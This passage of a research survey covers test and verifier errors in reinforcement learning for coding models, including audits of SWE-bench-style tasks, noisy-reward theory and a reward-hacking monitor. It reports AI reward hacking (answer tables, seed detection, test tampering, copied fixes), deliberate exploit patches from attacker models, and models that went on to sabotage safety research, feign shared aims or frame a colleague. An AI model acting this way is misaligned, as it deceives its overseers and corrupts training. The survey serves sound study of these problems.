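A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the 7,500 accepted tasks outperformed one trained on a comparison set at all five checkpoints that were compared. But the agent had rejected about nine in ten tasks in the comparison set, whereas it had accepted 42% of the whole pool, so the two sets differed more than audited and ordinary data would. Each model was also trained only once. A model can evidently still learn a great deal from a flawed collection. In a separate run on 3,606 unaudited tasks, the same Qwen model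 had already risen from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and the final run on the accepted tasks reached 65.0% with slightly different settings.

### Adding tests against wrong patches

The last row of the table covers the opposite error, in which tests accept incorrect patches. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 different patches that passed the tests on the audited tasks. They counted a patch as a false positive only if both auditing models classified it as wrong and a script showed that it had broken behaviour the original code and the reference solution shared. By this strict rule, 484 patches (26.1%) were false positives. Another 37.3% were undetermined.

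The group turned the scripts into 493 new tests covering 143 of the 512 tasks. In training, the average reward on those 143 tasks was about 13 points lower than before. Regrading patches from the earlier runs, which had never encountered the new tests, lowered their reward by about as much, so the drop is little evidence that the model learned from the stricter tests. By this estimate, the newly trained model passed the new tests 0.4 points more often than the earlier one in one run and 1.8 points more often in another. Its benchmark scores didn't change detectably.

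This null result has a narrow scope. The new tests caught only a quarter of the false positives in a sample of training patches, and the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so benchmark scores can't show whether the model wrote fewer such patches. Liu and colleagues did find a benefit when they strengthened the tests for all 4,889 tasks in a training set, having judged the original tests too loose. The model trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the one trained on the same tasks with the original tests had reached at most 55.5% after 350 steps. This gap is larger than the usual difference of about two points between repeated runs of their recipe, but each model was again trained only once.

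The SWE-Gym results are all limited to one small model, one collection and one training method, with 80 steps per run. The search for false negatives covered only fail-to-pass tests, and the search for false positives covered only damage to existing behaviour. Using the models cost at least $1.30 per audited task, not counting some of the agents' work. A cheaper audit may be enough, since GPT's initial ratings alone matched 95% of the final verdicts and Claude's matched 91%, but nobody has trained on tasks selected that way.

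### What it took to repair SWE-Bench Pro

After its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks with human-written requirements. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. After agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 broken. A parallel review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. This figure also includes tasks whose tests accept incomplete work.

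Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) set out to repair SWE-Bench Pro in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Agents flagged 200 tasks in the main review, and 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours, about two per task, deciding whether each complaint was justified. When an engineer edited a task description, the edit was accepted only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, wrote a solution to the new version that passed the hidden tests.

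The group repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. More than half of the repairs fixed the grading setup. Another 119 added a requirement that the tests enforced but the description had left out. In one task, the description told agents to use a folder's name as an application's name, so they reported "Sample.app", while the test expected "Sample". No agent had solved this task, but all five systems in the comparison did once the description said to remove the ".app" ending. The best system now solves 99.4% of the benchmark.

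That much human work is feasible for a benchmark but hard to extend to training data. The 404 hours average 33 minutes for each of the original 731 tasks. At the same rate, SWE-rebench V2's 32,079 tasks would take roughly 17,700 hours, or about nine years of full-time work for one engineer.

### Repairing a task or discarding it

All three groups that rewrote descriptions used roughly the same rule. The description should mention anything the test checks that a user would notice. If the test instead checks how the developers happened to write their fix, the task should be removed, because mentioning that detail would give away the solution or turn the task into copying.

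Two of Liu and colleagues' cases show the difference. In the project generator cookiecutter, an issue reported that the program deleted existing files when a particular kind of script failed. The tests also required the files to survive another kind of failure, a sensible requirement, so the agent added it to the description. In a tool for Azure virtual machines, the issue reported that an option was missing from the help text, but the test required a function to return that text instead of printing it. A patch that added the option to the printed help solved the user's problem but received no reward, and the agent rejected the task.

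| Project | Descriptions repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym audit (tests that reject correct fixes) | 184 | 914 |
| Arctic-SWE (missing requirements, restrictive tests) | 1,233 | 3,143 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 (unstated requirements) | 119 | 22 |

The two automated projects discarded most of the tasks, while the human engineers saved most of theirs. Part of the difference is that SWE-Bench Pro already had written requirements, which often needed only a short addition. The SWE-Gym audit was also strict. It accepted 184 of 588 attempted repairs, after checking that the new text did not reveal the solution and auditing each repaired task again.

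Successful repairs can greatly increase how often a model passes. In another moto task, the test requires a particular error message when code tries to remove a permission that doesn't exist. The Qwen model failed all eight attempts at the original task, but passed seven of eight after Zhang and colleagues added a sentence giving the message. Repaired tasks gained an average of 2.1 passes out of eight, while unchanged tasks gained none when the group measured them again. Some of that gain may come from hints. One repair in dvc had to name the function that the test calls, which also showed the agent where to make the fix.

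Nobody has shown that repairing flawed tasks is worth the effort for training. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had repaired descriptions, so the gains of 2.4 and 2.7 points mainly reflect removing flawed tasks and replacing them. A developer with many spare tasks can discard the doubtful ones with little loss. Repair matters more for benchmarks, because discarding tasks changes what they measure, and for kinds of work where tasks are scarce, such as projects in less common languages.

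## Tests that accept wrong solutions

*The Verification Horizon*, a paper by the Qwen team, distinguishes two ways that tests can give an undeserved reward. A solution may contain an honest mistake that no test covers, as when attempt B, which ignores oddness, passes a suite containing only the first two examples. A model may also engage in reward hacking, for example by storing answers to the tested inputs or copying the developers' fix from the internet. Better tests catch more honest mistakes and more stored answers, but a copied fix is correct code, so no test of the finished program can detect it.

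### How often wrong programs pass

One problem in HumanEval, the benchmark released with Codex, is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorted the shared elements and then converted them to a set, a Python structure that doesn't preserve order. The program passed all the original tests but failed when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, used EvalPlus, a system that enlarges test suites, to find wrong solutions that a benchmark's original tests had accepted. ChatGPT writes some difficult inputs for each problem, and a program makes many small changes to them, such as adding one to a number or repeating a list item. The reference solution supplies the expected outputs. This raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. Scores fell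 across the 26 models tested, with the largest drop between 19% and 29%, depending on how many attempts each model could make. Two open models that had not outscored ChatGPT on the original tests did so on the larger set. Some of the benchmark's reference solutions were also wrong.

A more alarming figure from the same period comes from *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), DeepMind's report on a system for programming contests. For APPS, a 2021 collection of programming problems, the DeepMind team took 50 problems that a small model had solved at least once in 10,000 tries, checked one passing program for each by hand, and found that 60% were wrong. It did the same for two other collections, with different numbers of tries. Researchers often repeat the APPS figure more broadly, as He and colleagues do, saying that 60% of the programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong.

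| Collection | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests, original tests | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 4% | 46% |

The 60% is based on 50 programs, so its margin of error is about 14 points. It is also not a false positive rate. If a weak model rarely writes a correct program, most of the programs that pass can be wrong even when the tests reject nearly all wrong ones.

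The share of passing programs that are wrong therefore depends heavily on which model wrote them. In one experiment, He and colleagues ran the tests from TACO, the contest collection described earlier, on programs for their hardest group of problems. Only 18% of the passing programs by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were correct, compared with 63% of those by GPT-4o.

The last two rows of the table show the benefit of better tests. The DeepMind team altered existing test inputs and kept a new one only if 30 correct solutions produced the same output. It also removed problems that still had too few tests. The average number of tests rose from 12 to 204, and the share of wrong programs fell from 62% to 4%. Many slow programs still passed, because small changes to small inputs rarely produce a test that takes long to run.

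*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured false positive rates using human submissions to 2,000 contest problems with known verdicts. Four existing test collections, including TACO and the one by He and colleagues, accepted between 14% and 25% of the wrong submissions. Shi and colleagues then had an agent study wrong programs that had passed, run them on small inputs to find a weakness, and write code that generates a test to expose it. An accepted solution supplied the expected output. With these tests added, the suites accepted only about 4% of wrong submissions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. The rate may be higher for new programs, since the agent designed its tests to defeat particular submissions.

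How well tests target a program's weaknesses matters more than how many tests there are. *CodeContests+* (2025) reports that its new test suite judged programs significantly more accurately than the one in CodeContests, despite being a quarter the size. Finding a program's weaknesses is hard, though. In Shi and colleagues' trial, DeepSeek V3.2 found a failing input for 65% of the wrong programs when it could reason first, and for 24% when it could not.

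### Attacking repository tasks

The SWE-Gym audit classified about a quarter of the passing patches it collected as wrong. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (June 2026, revised November), Rajan asked how many tasks would accept a bad patch from a model that was trying to write one.

The attacker, a Claude model, received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution. It was told to write up to three patches that passed the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran this attack on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, another model then wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, including some cases stated in the issue. Rajan counted a task as hackable if a passing patch and the reference solution gave different results on at least one of these inputs.

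| Attacker | Tasks it could pass | Hackable tasks | Differs on a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 32 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference (average of three runs) | 24 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A patch that differs from the reference is not always wrong, because it may handle an unspecified case in another reasonable way. The last column is the stricter measure. Rajan read Sonnet 4's passing patches and found a clear hack in 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%). The sample covers only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

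The large difference between the two Claude models comes mostly from how many tasks each could pass. Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 tasks, 11 of which were hackable, while Sonnet 5.5 passed on 32 in its first run, 28 of which were hackable. When an attacker can pass a task's tests, it seems it can usually do so with a patch that behaves differently from the reference. Sonnet 5.5 found more weaknesses with repeated attempts, reaching 35 of the 49 tasks (71%) over three runs.

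A hackability rate could in principle approach 100%, since a program that stores the right answer for every tested input can pass almost any fixed suite. The rate therefore depends on the tests, the attacker and the information the attacker received. It doesn't predict how often a model in training will submit a bad patch, because that model usually sees neither the hidden tests nor the reference solution and isn't told to cheat.

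The reported rate also depends on whether passing patches are checked against the reference solution. Rajan's June version did not make this check and reported a rate of 28.6% for Sonnet 4, but in three of the 14 tasks counted as hackable, every passing patch was just the reference solution. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" matched it. For a small fault, the real fix may be the shortest patch that passes. The model may also have remembered some of these fixes.

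Tests can still accept wrong solutions after extensive human repair. Rajan tried to hack 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, the version that engineers had repaired, and confirmed a hack in 23. One of the patches was just a table of answers to the tested queries. Hacks were less common in other benchmarks, with 9 in 112 tasks from DeepSWE and 2 in 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1.

### Wrong patches in training data

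To see what ordinary attempts contain, Rajan examined the 5,016 successful attempts on SWE-smith tasks that the SWE-smith team had used to train its model by imitation. These attempts had been selected because they passed the tests, much as a reward would select them. Rajan excluded patches that matched the reference, then ran one of the remaining patches per task in 12 projects and got results for 873 patches.

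Of the 873 patches, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4% did so on a case that the issue described. A model reviewed the patches in that 19.4% and judged 60 of them, or 6.9% of the total, to be wrong fixes. It judged another 91 harmless, with differences such as the order or formatting of results, and was unsure about 18. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged 32 more to be wrong. No person labelled the cases, so the estimate depends on the models' judgments. It is 6.4% if both models must judge a patch wrong and 10.5% if one is enough.

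The wrong fixes earned both kinds of undeserved reward. One patch loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have, which could be an honest mistake. Another detected the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a prepared table.

Rajan applied similar checks to three other sets of passing patches. The first came from R2E-Gym, another collection of repository tasks, whose developers had released the attempts used to train a model. The second came from Open-SWE-Traces, NVIDIA's collection of attempts on SWE-rebench V2 tasks. The third came from the five highest-scoring models on the DeepSWE leaderboard whose patches were available.

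| Source of the passing patches | Patches checked | Differ on a stated case | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith training data | 873 | 19.4% | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym training data | 485 | 16.7% | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | not reported | 2.3% |
| DeepSWE leaderboard | 1,344 | 40.3% | 0.9% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the last two audits required several model reviews to agree before counting a patch as wrong. In Open-SWE-Traces, two of the nine wrong patches passed because the tests checked only unrelated work from the same pull request, so an agent could ignore the issue and still get full reward.

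The standard of proof can greatly change the measured rate of wrong solutions that pass. Rajan cites TestJack, a system that writes extra tests for each passing attempt and keeps those that the reference solution passes. TestJack rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE, compared with Rajan's 0.9%. The two studies used different models and attempts, but much of the gap probably comes from what they counted. An extra test can reject a patch for any difference from the reference, while Rajan also required reviewers to agree that the difference violated the task. The true rate may be well above 0.9%, which Rajan describes as a lower bound.

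### Adding tests to close the gaps

Writing a new test to catch each bad patch can introduce new errors. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests for 11 tasks and ran them on the reference solutions. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference solution. Typical faults included importing code from the wrong place and expecting the opposite of what the documentation specified. In training, tests like these would replace false positives with false negatives, and some would reject every correct solution.

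A test can pass on the reference solution and still accept the bad patch, so discarding tests that fail on the reference solves only part of the problem. Rajan asked a model to judge whether each test would block the bad patch it targeted, then ran the tests to check. Even after tests that failed on the reference were removed, the model was wrong in 16 of the 42 checkable cases where it said a test would block the patch. In a run without that filter, the model reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, but only one was.

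The reliable procedure is to run each new test on both the reference patch and the wrong patch, and keep the test only if the reference passes and the wrong patch fails. In later work on the SWE-smith data, Rajan obtained such tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches. These tests could still reject other correct solutions.

Developers can also test a verifier before training starts. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, did this by adapting fuzzing, which finds faults in software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs. Ray gave wrong programs to a small code checker built with deliberate faults, including accepting printed text in place of a returned value and running only tests that the model could see. The checker accepted 55.7% of the programs, while a stricter version accepted none. Rejecting printed text accounted for about half of the improvement, and adding hidden tests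 accounted for the rest.

In a similar experiment with a faulty maths checker, Ray tested how easily a program could find such faults using only the reward. A simple search averaged a reward of 0.97 out of 1, although only 15% of its answers were right. Random trials usually found an exploitable answer within two tries. These rates don't apply to real verifiers, because Ray planted the faults and chose answers likely to trigger them. But the experiment shows that a search can find a checker's weaknesses without access to its code.

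### Rewards obtained by shortcuts

Agents have more ways to cheat than programs that only return an answer, because they can read files, run commands and sometimes use the internet. The Qwen team removed later changes from each project's history, where an agent might find the fix, and turned off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. The team then reviewed what a Qwen model did while attempting the tasks.

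Overall, the model passed in 60.0% of attempts. Attempts that tampered with tests or the grading setup passed less often, at 47.3% and 41.5% respectively. The team took this as a sign that its precautions had made tampering less effective, although an agent may also be more likely to tamper when it is already failing. The model retrieved material containing the solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72.3% of those passed, so training would tend to reinforce this behavior.

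The team responded by adding a monitor to reinforcement learning. The monitor checks the record of each attempt, including commands, internet access and edited files, against a list of suspicious patterns and reduces the reward for any behaviour that matches. An agent regularly reviews new attempts for shortcuts not yet on the list, and the team adds the ones that recur.

The effect on three versions of SWE-bench was large. The figures below are averages over the three versions, and the last row is the sum of the first two rows.

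| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight points, even though the share of passes without a detected shortcut rose by 20 points. Someone comparing the models by test results alone would have chosen the one that cheated more. During training, the unmonitored model's pass rate stayed high, but its rate of passes without a detected shortcut dropped sharply towards the end.

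In its introduction, the Qwen team credits these results to both the monitor and a filter for low-quality tasks, but the detailed comparison is between training with and without the monitor. The 0.56% also includes only shortcuts that the monitor recognizes. Since training penalized those shortcuts, the model could have learned others that the monitor missed. The regular reviews reduce this risk but can't rule it out, and an independent check of the passing attempts would give a better estimate.

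### Effects beyond coding

Reward hacking may also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks with exploitable graders. Models that learned to hack the graders also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and sometimes pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow behaviour to broader misconduct "emergent misalignment".

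Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it with GRPO on 103 coding problems that had deliberately incorrect tests and included hints about how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it did so on nearly every attempt by the end of training. They then put the models in unrelated situations, including one where a model could frame a colleague for misconduct to expand its own role. Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to hack. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack, or when the model was trained in a version of the environment without the exploitable flaws.

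The effect varies in strength between models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Given hints about the exploits, all four learned to hack under most training settings, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One model with 32 billion parameters framed the colleague in 27% of trials, while the largest, with 120 billion, hardly changed. When a small model learned about the exploits from invented documents instead of hints, it framed the colleague in 65% of trials in one run.

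How developers describe test hacking to a model during training may affect whether it misbehaves more widely. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this setting, so that it doesn't learn to associate the behaviour with misconduct in general. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this prevented most of the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny got the same result, but they report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit. Even when the method works, the model still learns to cheat on its coding tasks, so developers still need a reliable verifier.

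How far the hacking itself spreads is also unclear. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that learned from examples of low-stakes hacks and then found new ones in other environments, but *Countdown-Code* (2026) lists the spread of reward hacking beyond code as an open question. The experiments by Jose and Stastny and by Golechha and colleagues also concern deliberate exploits, so they don't test whether rewarding a model for honest mistakes, which may be more common in ordinary test suites, has a similar effect.

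## How much reward error training tolerates

Models can still improve when the test suites used to reward them pass some wrong code and fail some correct code, as the small Qwen model did on the unaudited SWE-Gym tasks. Some errors only slow training, while others stop or reverse the improvement, and a suite's overall error rate poorly predicts which will happen.

### The gap between right and wrong programs

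GRPO compares rollouts on the same task, so a verifier can be useful without always being right. It has to accept correct programs more often than wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a theory of noisy rewards on that difference, which they call J:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct programs that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect programs that it accepts. J is TPR minus FPR. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, one that guesses at random has a J of 0, and one that accepts incorrect programs more often than correct ones has a negative J.

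J is also the gap in expected reward between a correct program and a wrong one. With rewards of 0 and 1, a program's expected reward is its chance of acceptance, which is TPR if it is correct and FPR if it is wrong, so the gap is TPR − FPR, or J. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean from every reward, which leaves the gap unchanged, and divides by the standard deviation σ, which makes the gap J/σ.

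In the earlier example, the suite accepts 90% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones, on a task that the model gets right 10% of the time. A third of the rewards go to wrong code, yet J is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. The mean reward is 0.135, so a correct program scores 0.765 above it on average and a wrong one 0.085 below. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.34 gives a gap of about 2.5 between them, compared with 3.3 for a perfect verifier. The average update is still in the right direction, but about three-quarters as large as it would be with a perfect verifier.

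To predict a whole training run, Rad and colleagues follow p, the probability that the model answers a task wrongly. In the simplest version of their theory, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. Above zero, p falls towards 0 and the model improves. At zero there is no systematic change, and below zero p rises until the model is always wrong. Rad and colleagues summarise the first case as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors delay the result without changing it.

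A verifier that sometimes rejects correct programs can delay training considerably. Late in training, the remaining error is inversely proportional to the training time with such a verifier, but to the square of the training time with one that never rejects a correct program. Cutting the error to a hundredth therefore requires 100 times as much training instead of 10 times.

The theory assumes that the chance of a false verdict depends only on whether the program is correct, so every wrong program is equally likely to be accepted. It also assumes that the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong at the start, that each small update uses fresh rollouts, and that no penalty holds the model near its starting point. Basic GRPO does include such a penalty, so training settles where the penalty balances the effect of the reward, and a lower J weakens that effect. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El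 Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that random errors always lower the final accuracy in this case. In its experiments the loss ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, although Gupta and Joshi point out that the setup omitted clipping, which may account for part of the loss.

### Crossing the threshold

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems. They ran the real tests, then flipped each verdict with a set probability. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate validation problems. The table shows averages over five runs after two passes through the training problems.

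| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The reversal occurs where the theory predicts. The experiment can't confirm that reward errors only slow learning without lowering the final accuracy ("rate, not fate"), because the runs stopped after 1,410 updates, when the two effects would still be hard to distinguish. In either case, a developer with a fixed budget gets a smaller improvement. At a J of 0.7, the model gained 5.8 points instead of 8.0.

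False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J of 0.3. The formula accounts for this early in training. On a task that the model solves 12.8% of the time, J/σ is about 1.6 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.7 if they are all false positives, because most programs are wrong and accepting 70% of them adds a great deal of random variation. (Rad and colleagues cite the late-training rates as support, but those favour the verifier with no false negatives, which did worse here.)

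Few test suites accept wrong programs at a higher rate than correct ones overall, but J can vary by task, and a test that rejects every program has a J of zero.

### Random flips on short exercises

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured tolerance for reward errors on MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a set of short exercises with three tests each. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 problems and scored it on 90 others, mainly by the share of tests its programs passed. Each time a problem came up in the main experiment, the training software chose whether to reverse every test result for the whole group of rollouts.

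Without reversals, the model scored 89.0% late in training. On average, its score fell by no more than 1 point when the software reversed up to 20% of groups, by 1.4 points at 25%, and by 2.0 points at 30%. Peak scores fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. The small drops are uncertain because one validation problem is worth 1.1 points and each setting had only three to six runs. At 20%, the 95% interval extends from a drop of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

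Reversals average out because reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. In the earlier group of eight rollouts with two passes, a pass gets +1.73 normally and −1.73 after a reversal. If the software reverses one such group in five, the average is (4 × 1.73 − 1.73) / 5, or +1.04, which is 60% of the normal advantage. In general, a reversal probability of q multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 2q, which equals J when both error rates are q. At 50%, the reversals cancel the signal, but the model still improved somewhat, at least partly because the software never reversed a separate penalty for leaving out the code.

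Flipping results one at a time did more harm than reversing whole groups. The peak score was 90.0% with no errors and 89.1% with 10% of groups reversed, but it fell to 86.4% when Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of 10% of individual programs, and to 85.4% when they flipped 10% of individual test results. Some of the difference may come from groups in which every program deserves the same reward. Reversing such a group leaves its rewards equal, so the weights don't change. Flipping individual programs makes the rewards unequal, and the update then depends only on which results happened to be flipped. With the experiment's 16 rollouts per problem, a 10% flip rate puts at least one false result into 81% of these groups. Flaky tests are more like the individual flips, so the 20% figure probably overstates how many flaky results training can tolerate.

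Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one marked more failures as passes. A judge's mistakes depend on what it reads, so the model being trained can learn to write programs that cause them. The experiment doesn't establish that this happened, because it had only one run per judge and didn't examine what the model had learned.

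### Errors that recur

A test suite with a gap accepts the same wrong program every time. Suppose a suite always accepts attempt B, the program that ignores oddness, and rejects every other wrong program. At first, 10% of the model's programs are correct, 10% are attempt B and 80% are wrong in other ways. The suite accepts one in nine wrong programs, so J is 0.89, far above the threshold.

Correct programs and attempt B always earn the same reward, so training favours them equally. Once the other mistakes have disappeared, half of the model's programs are correct and half are attempt B. The suite now accepts every wrong program that the model writes, so J has fallen to zero and training stops. The suite's false positive rate rose because the model's mistakes changed, even though the suite stayed the same.

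In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied recurring errors by introducing one fault at a time into an otherwise perfect checker. They used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to add and subtract long decimal numbers. Both models started with a true reward of about 20%.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen, final accuracy | OLMo, final accuracy |
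|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Recurring false negatives did little harm because the models learned to avoid them. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed training, since Qwen switched to Chinese.

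Recurring false positives were much worse, though their effects depended on the trigger word. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and mostly still did the arithmetic. Models rewarded for "python" learned to write code they couldn't run and make up its output. Egashira and colleagues argue that rewarding a trigger leaves some useful behaviour in place if outputs containing it are right more often than the model's other outputs. If those outputs are wrong more often, they argue, rewarding a common trigger destroys the skill. In trials with three-word phrases, the model rewarded for "to the result", which tended to appear in correct answers, ended at 68% accuracy. The model rewarded for "Reason step by", which was about as common but tended to appear in wrong answers, ended at 2% and repeated its instructions instead of solving the problem.

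Models did worse when the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer than when it accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker produced fewer false positives at the start. The one-sided fault apparently pushed the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

The consistency of the false reward mattered more. When "python" earned it only half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost normally. A wrong answer containing the word then received an average reward of 0.5, while a correct answer still received 1.

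The same patterns appeared in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But these faults were far easier to exploit than most gaps in a test suite, because a single word worked on every question. They show the harm that recurring errors can do, but not how often real tests cause it.

### A real suite with real gaps

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested the effect of gaps that already existed in a widely used test suite. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main analysis before seeing the data. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 MBPP tasks in two versions, with five runs of 400 updates each. One version took its reward from the original tests, about three per task, and the other used only the extra tests from the EvalPlus project, about 105 per task.

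Zhang then graded both versions with extra tests on 292 tasks kept out of training. The model trained on the larger suite led by 0.20 points. The upper bound on its lead was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance.

The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. About 15% of the programs they rewarded failed the extra tests. Zhang classified all 2,821 of these cases and found that 47.6% of the programs were truly wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The others failed for reasons such as an extra test that rejected correct code or an input the task didn't allow.

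The small gap looks less reassuring because neither model learned much. Training raised scores by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval. A loss of 1.5 points would have cancelled most of that improvement, and a loss of 0.75 would have cancelled over a third. The experiment rules out a large drop in ability, but not the loss of a substantial part of the possible gain from training.

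There was no sign of a plateau or collapse. The false rewards were concentrated in a minority of tasks. On 77 tasks that Zhang had flagged before training, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the others. The models also did not settle on one trick, since all 55 truly wrong programs were different on the task that kept producing the most false rewards. Untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and the share of false rewards did not grow during training. It did not grow in runs of 800 updates with two other small models either, although only one of those comparisons could have detected a modest rise.

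### How the findings fit together

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm from a reward error depends mainly on whether a model can find the error and reproduce it. The planted "python" fault rewarded the same habit on every question. The gaps in the MBPP tests each rewarded a different mistake on a particular task, so learning one mistake did little to earn rewards on other tasks.

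Wrong answer keys are an intermediate case because they are wrong every time, but a model can't learn a general habit that exploits them. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that models trained on incorrect maths answers did 8–10% worse than models trained on correct ones. In tasks that turn questions into database queries, real human labelling errors lowered accuracy by 5–12%. Earlier studies had reported little loss from data that was supposedly all wrong, but Zhu and Kang showed that the data contained correct answers.

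Tolerance also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. A model can also exploit a trigger only if it can produce it. One instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault triggered by that word had no effect. Larger models might find gaps that Zhang's small ones missed, just as the stronger Claude attacker found more ways to get past repository tests.

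A short training run exaggerates the harm of random errors if the model would have caught up with more training. It can also hide the harm of a recurring error that the model has not yet learned to exploit. In the SWE-Gym comparison, for example, the models diverged only late in training.

A benchmark can also hide harm if it has the same gaps as the training tests. Gains may also have little to do with the skill being measured. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, many early answers ran out of space, so part of the large improvement may have come from learning to finish. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study raised a Qwen maths model's benchmark score by 21 points with random rewards and by 29 with correct ones. Other model families gained little or got worse, and one proposed explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. Similar doubts apply to MBPP, which dates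 from 2021 and is older than all the models trained on it here.

Almost all of this evidence comes from maths and short programs. Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covered work up to September 2026, found no training studies of verifier errors in agent tasks. The SWE-Gym and Arctic-SWE comparisons begin to fill that gap.

### Correcting for errors

A developer who knows how often a verifier errs at random can correct the average reward for those errors. El Mansouri and colleagues show that a program's expected reward is FPR plus J times its true reward, so subtracting FPR from the observed reward and dividing by J recovers the true reward on average. For the suite with error rates of 5% and 10%, a pass becomes 1.12 and a failure becomes −0.06, so correct programs average 1 and wrong ones average 0.

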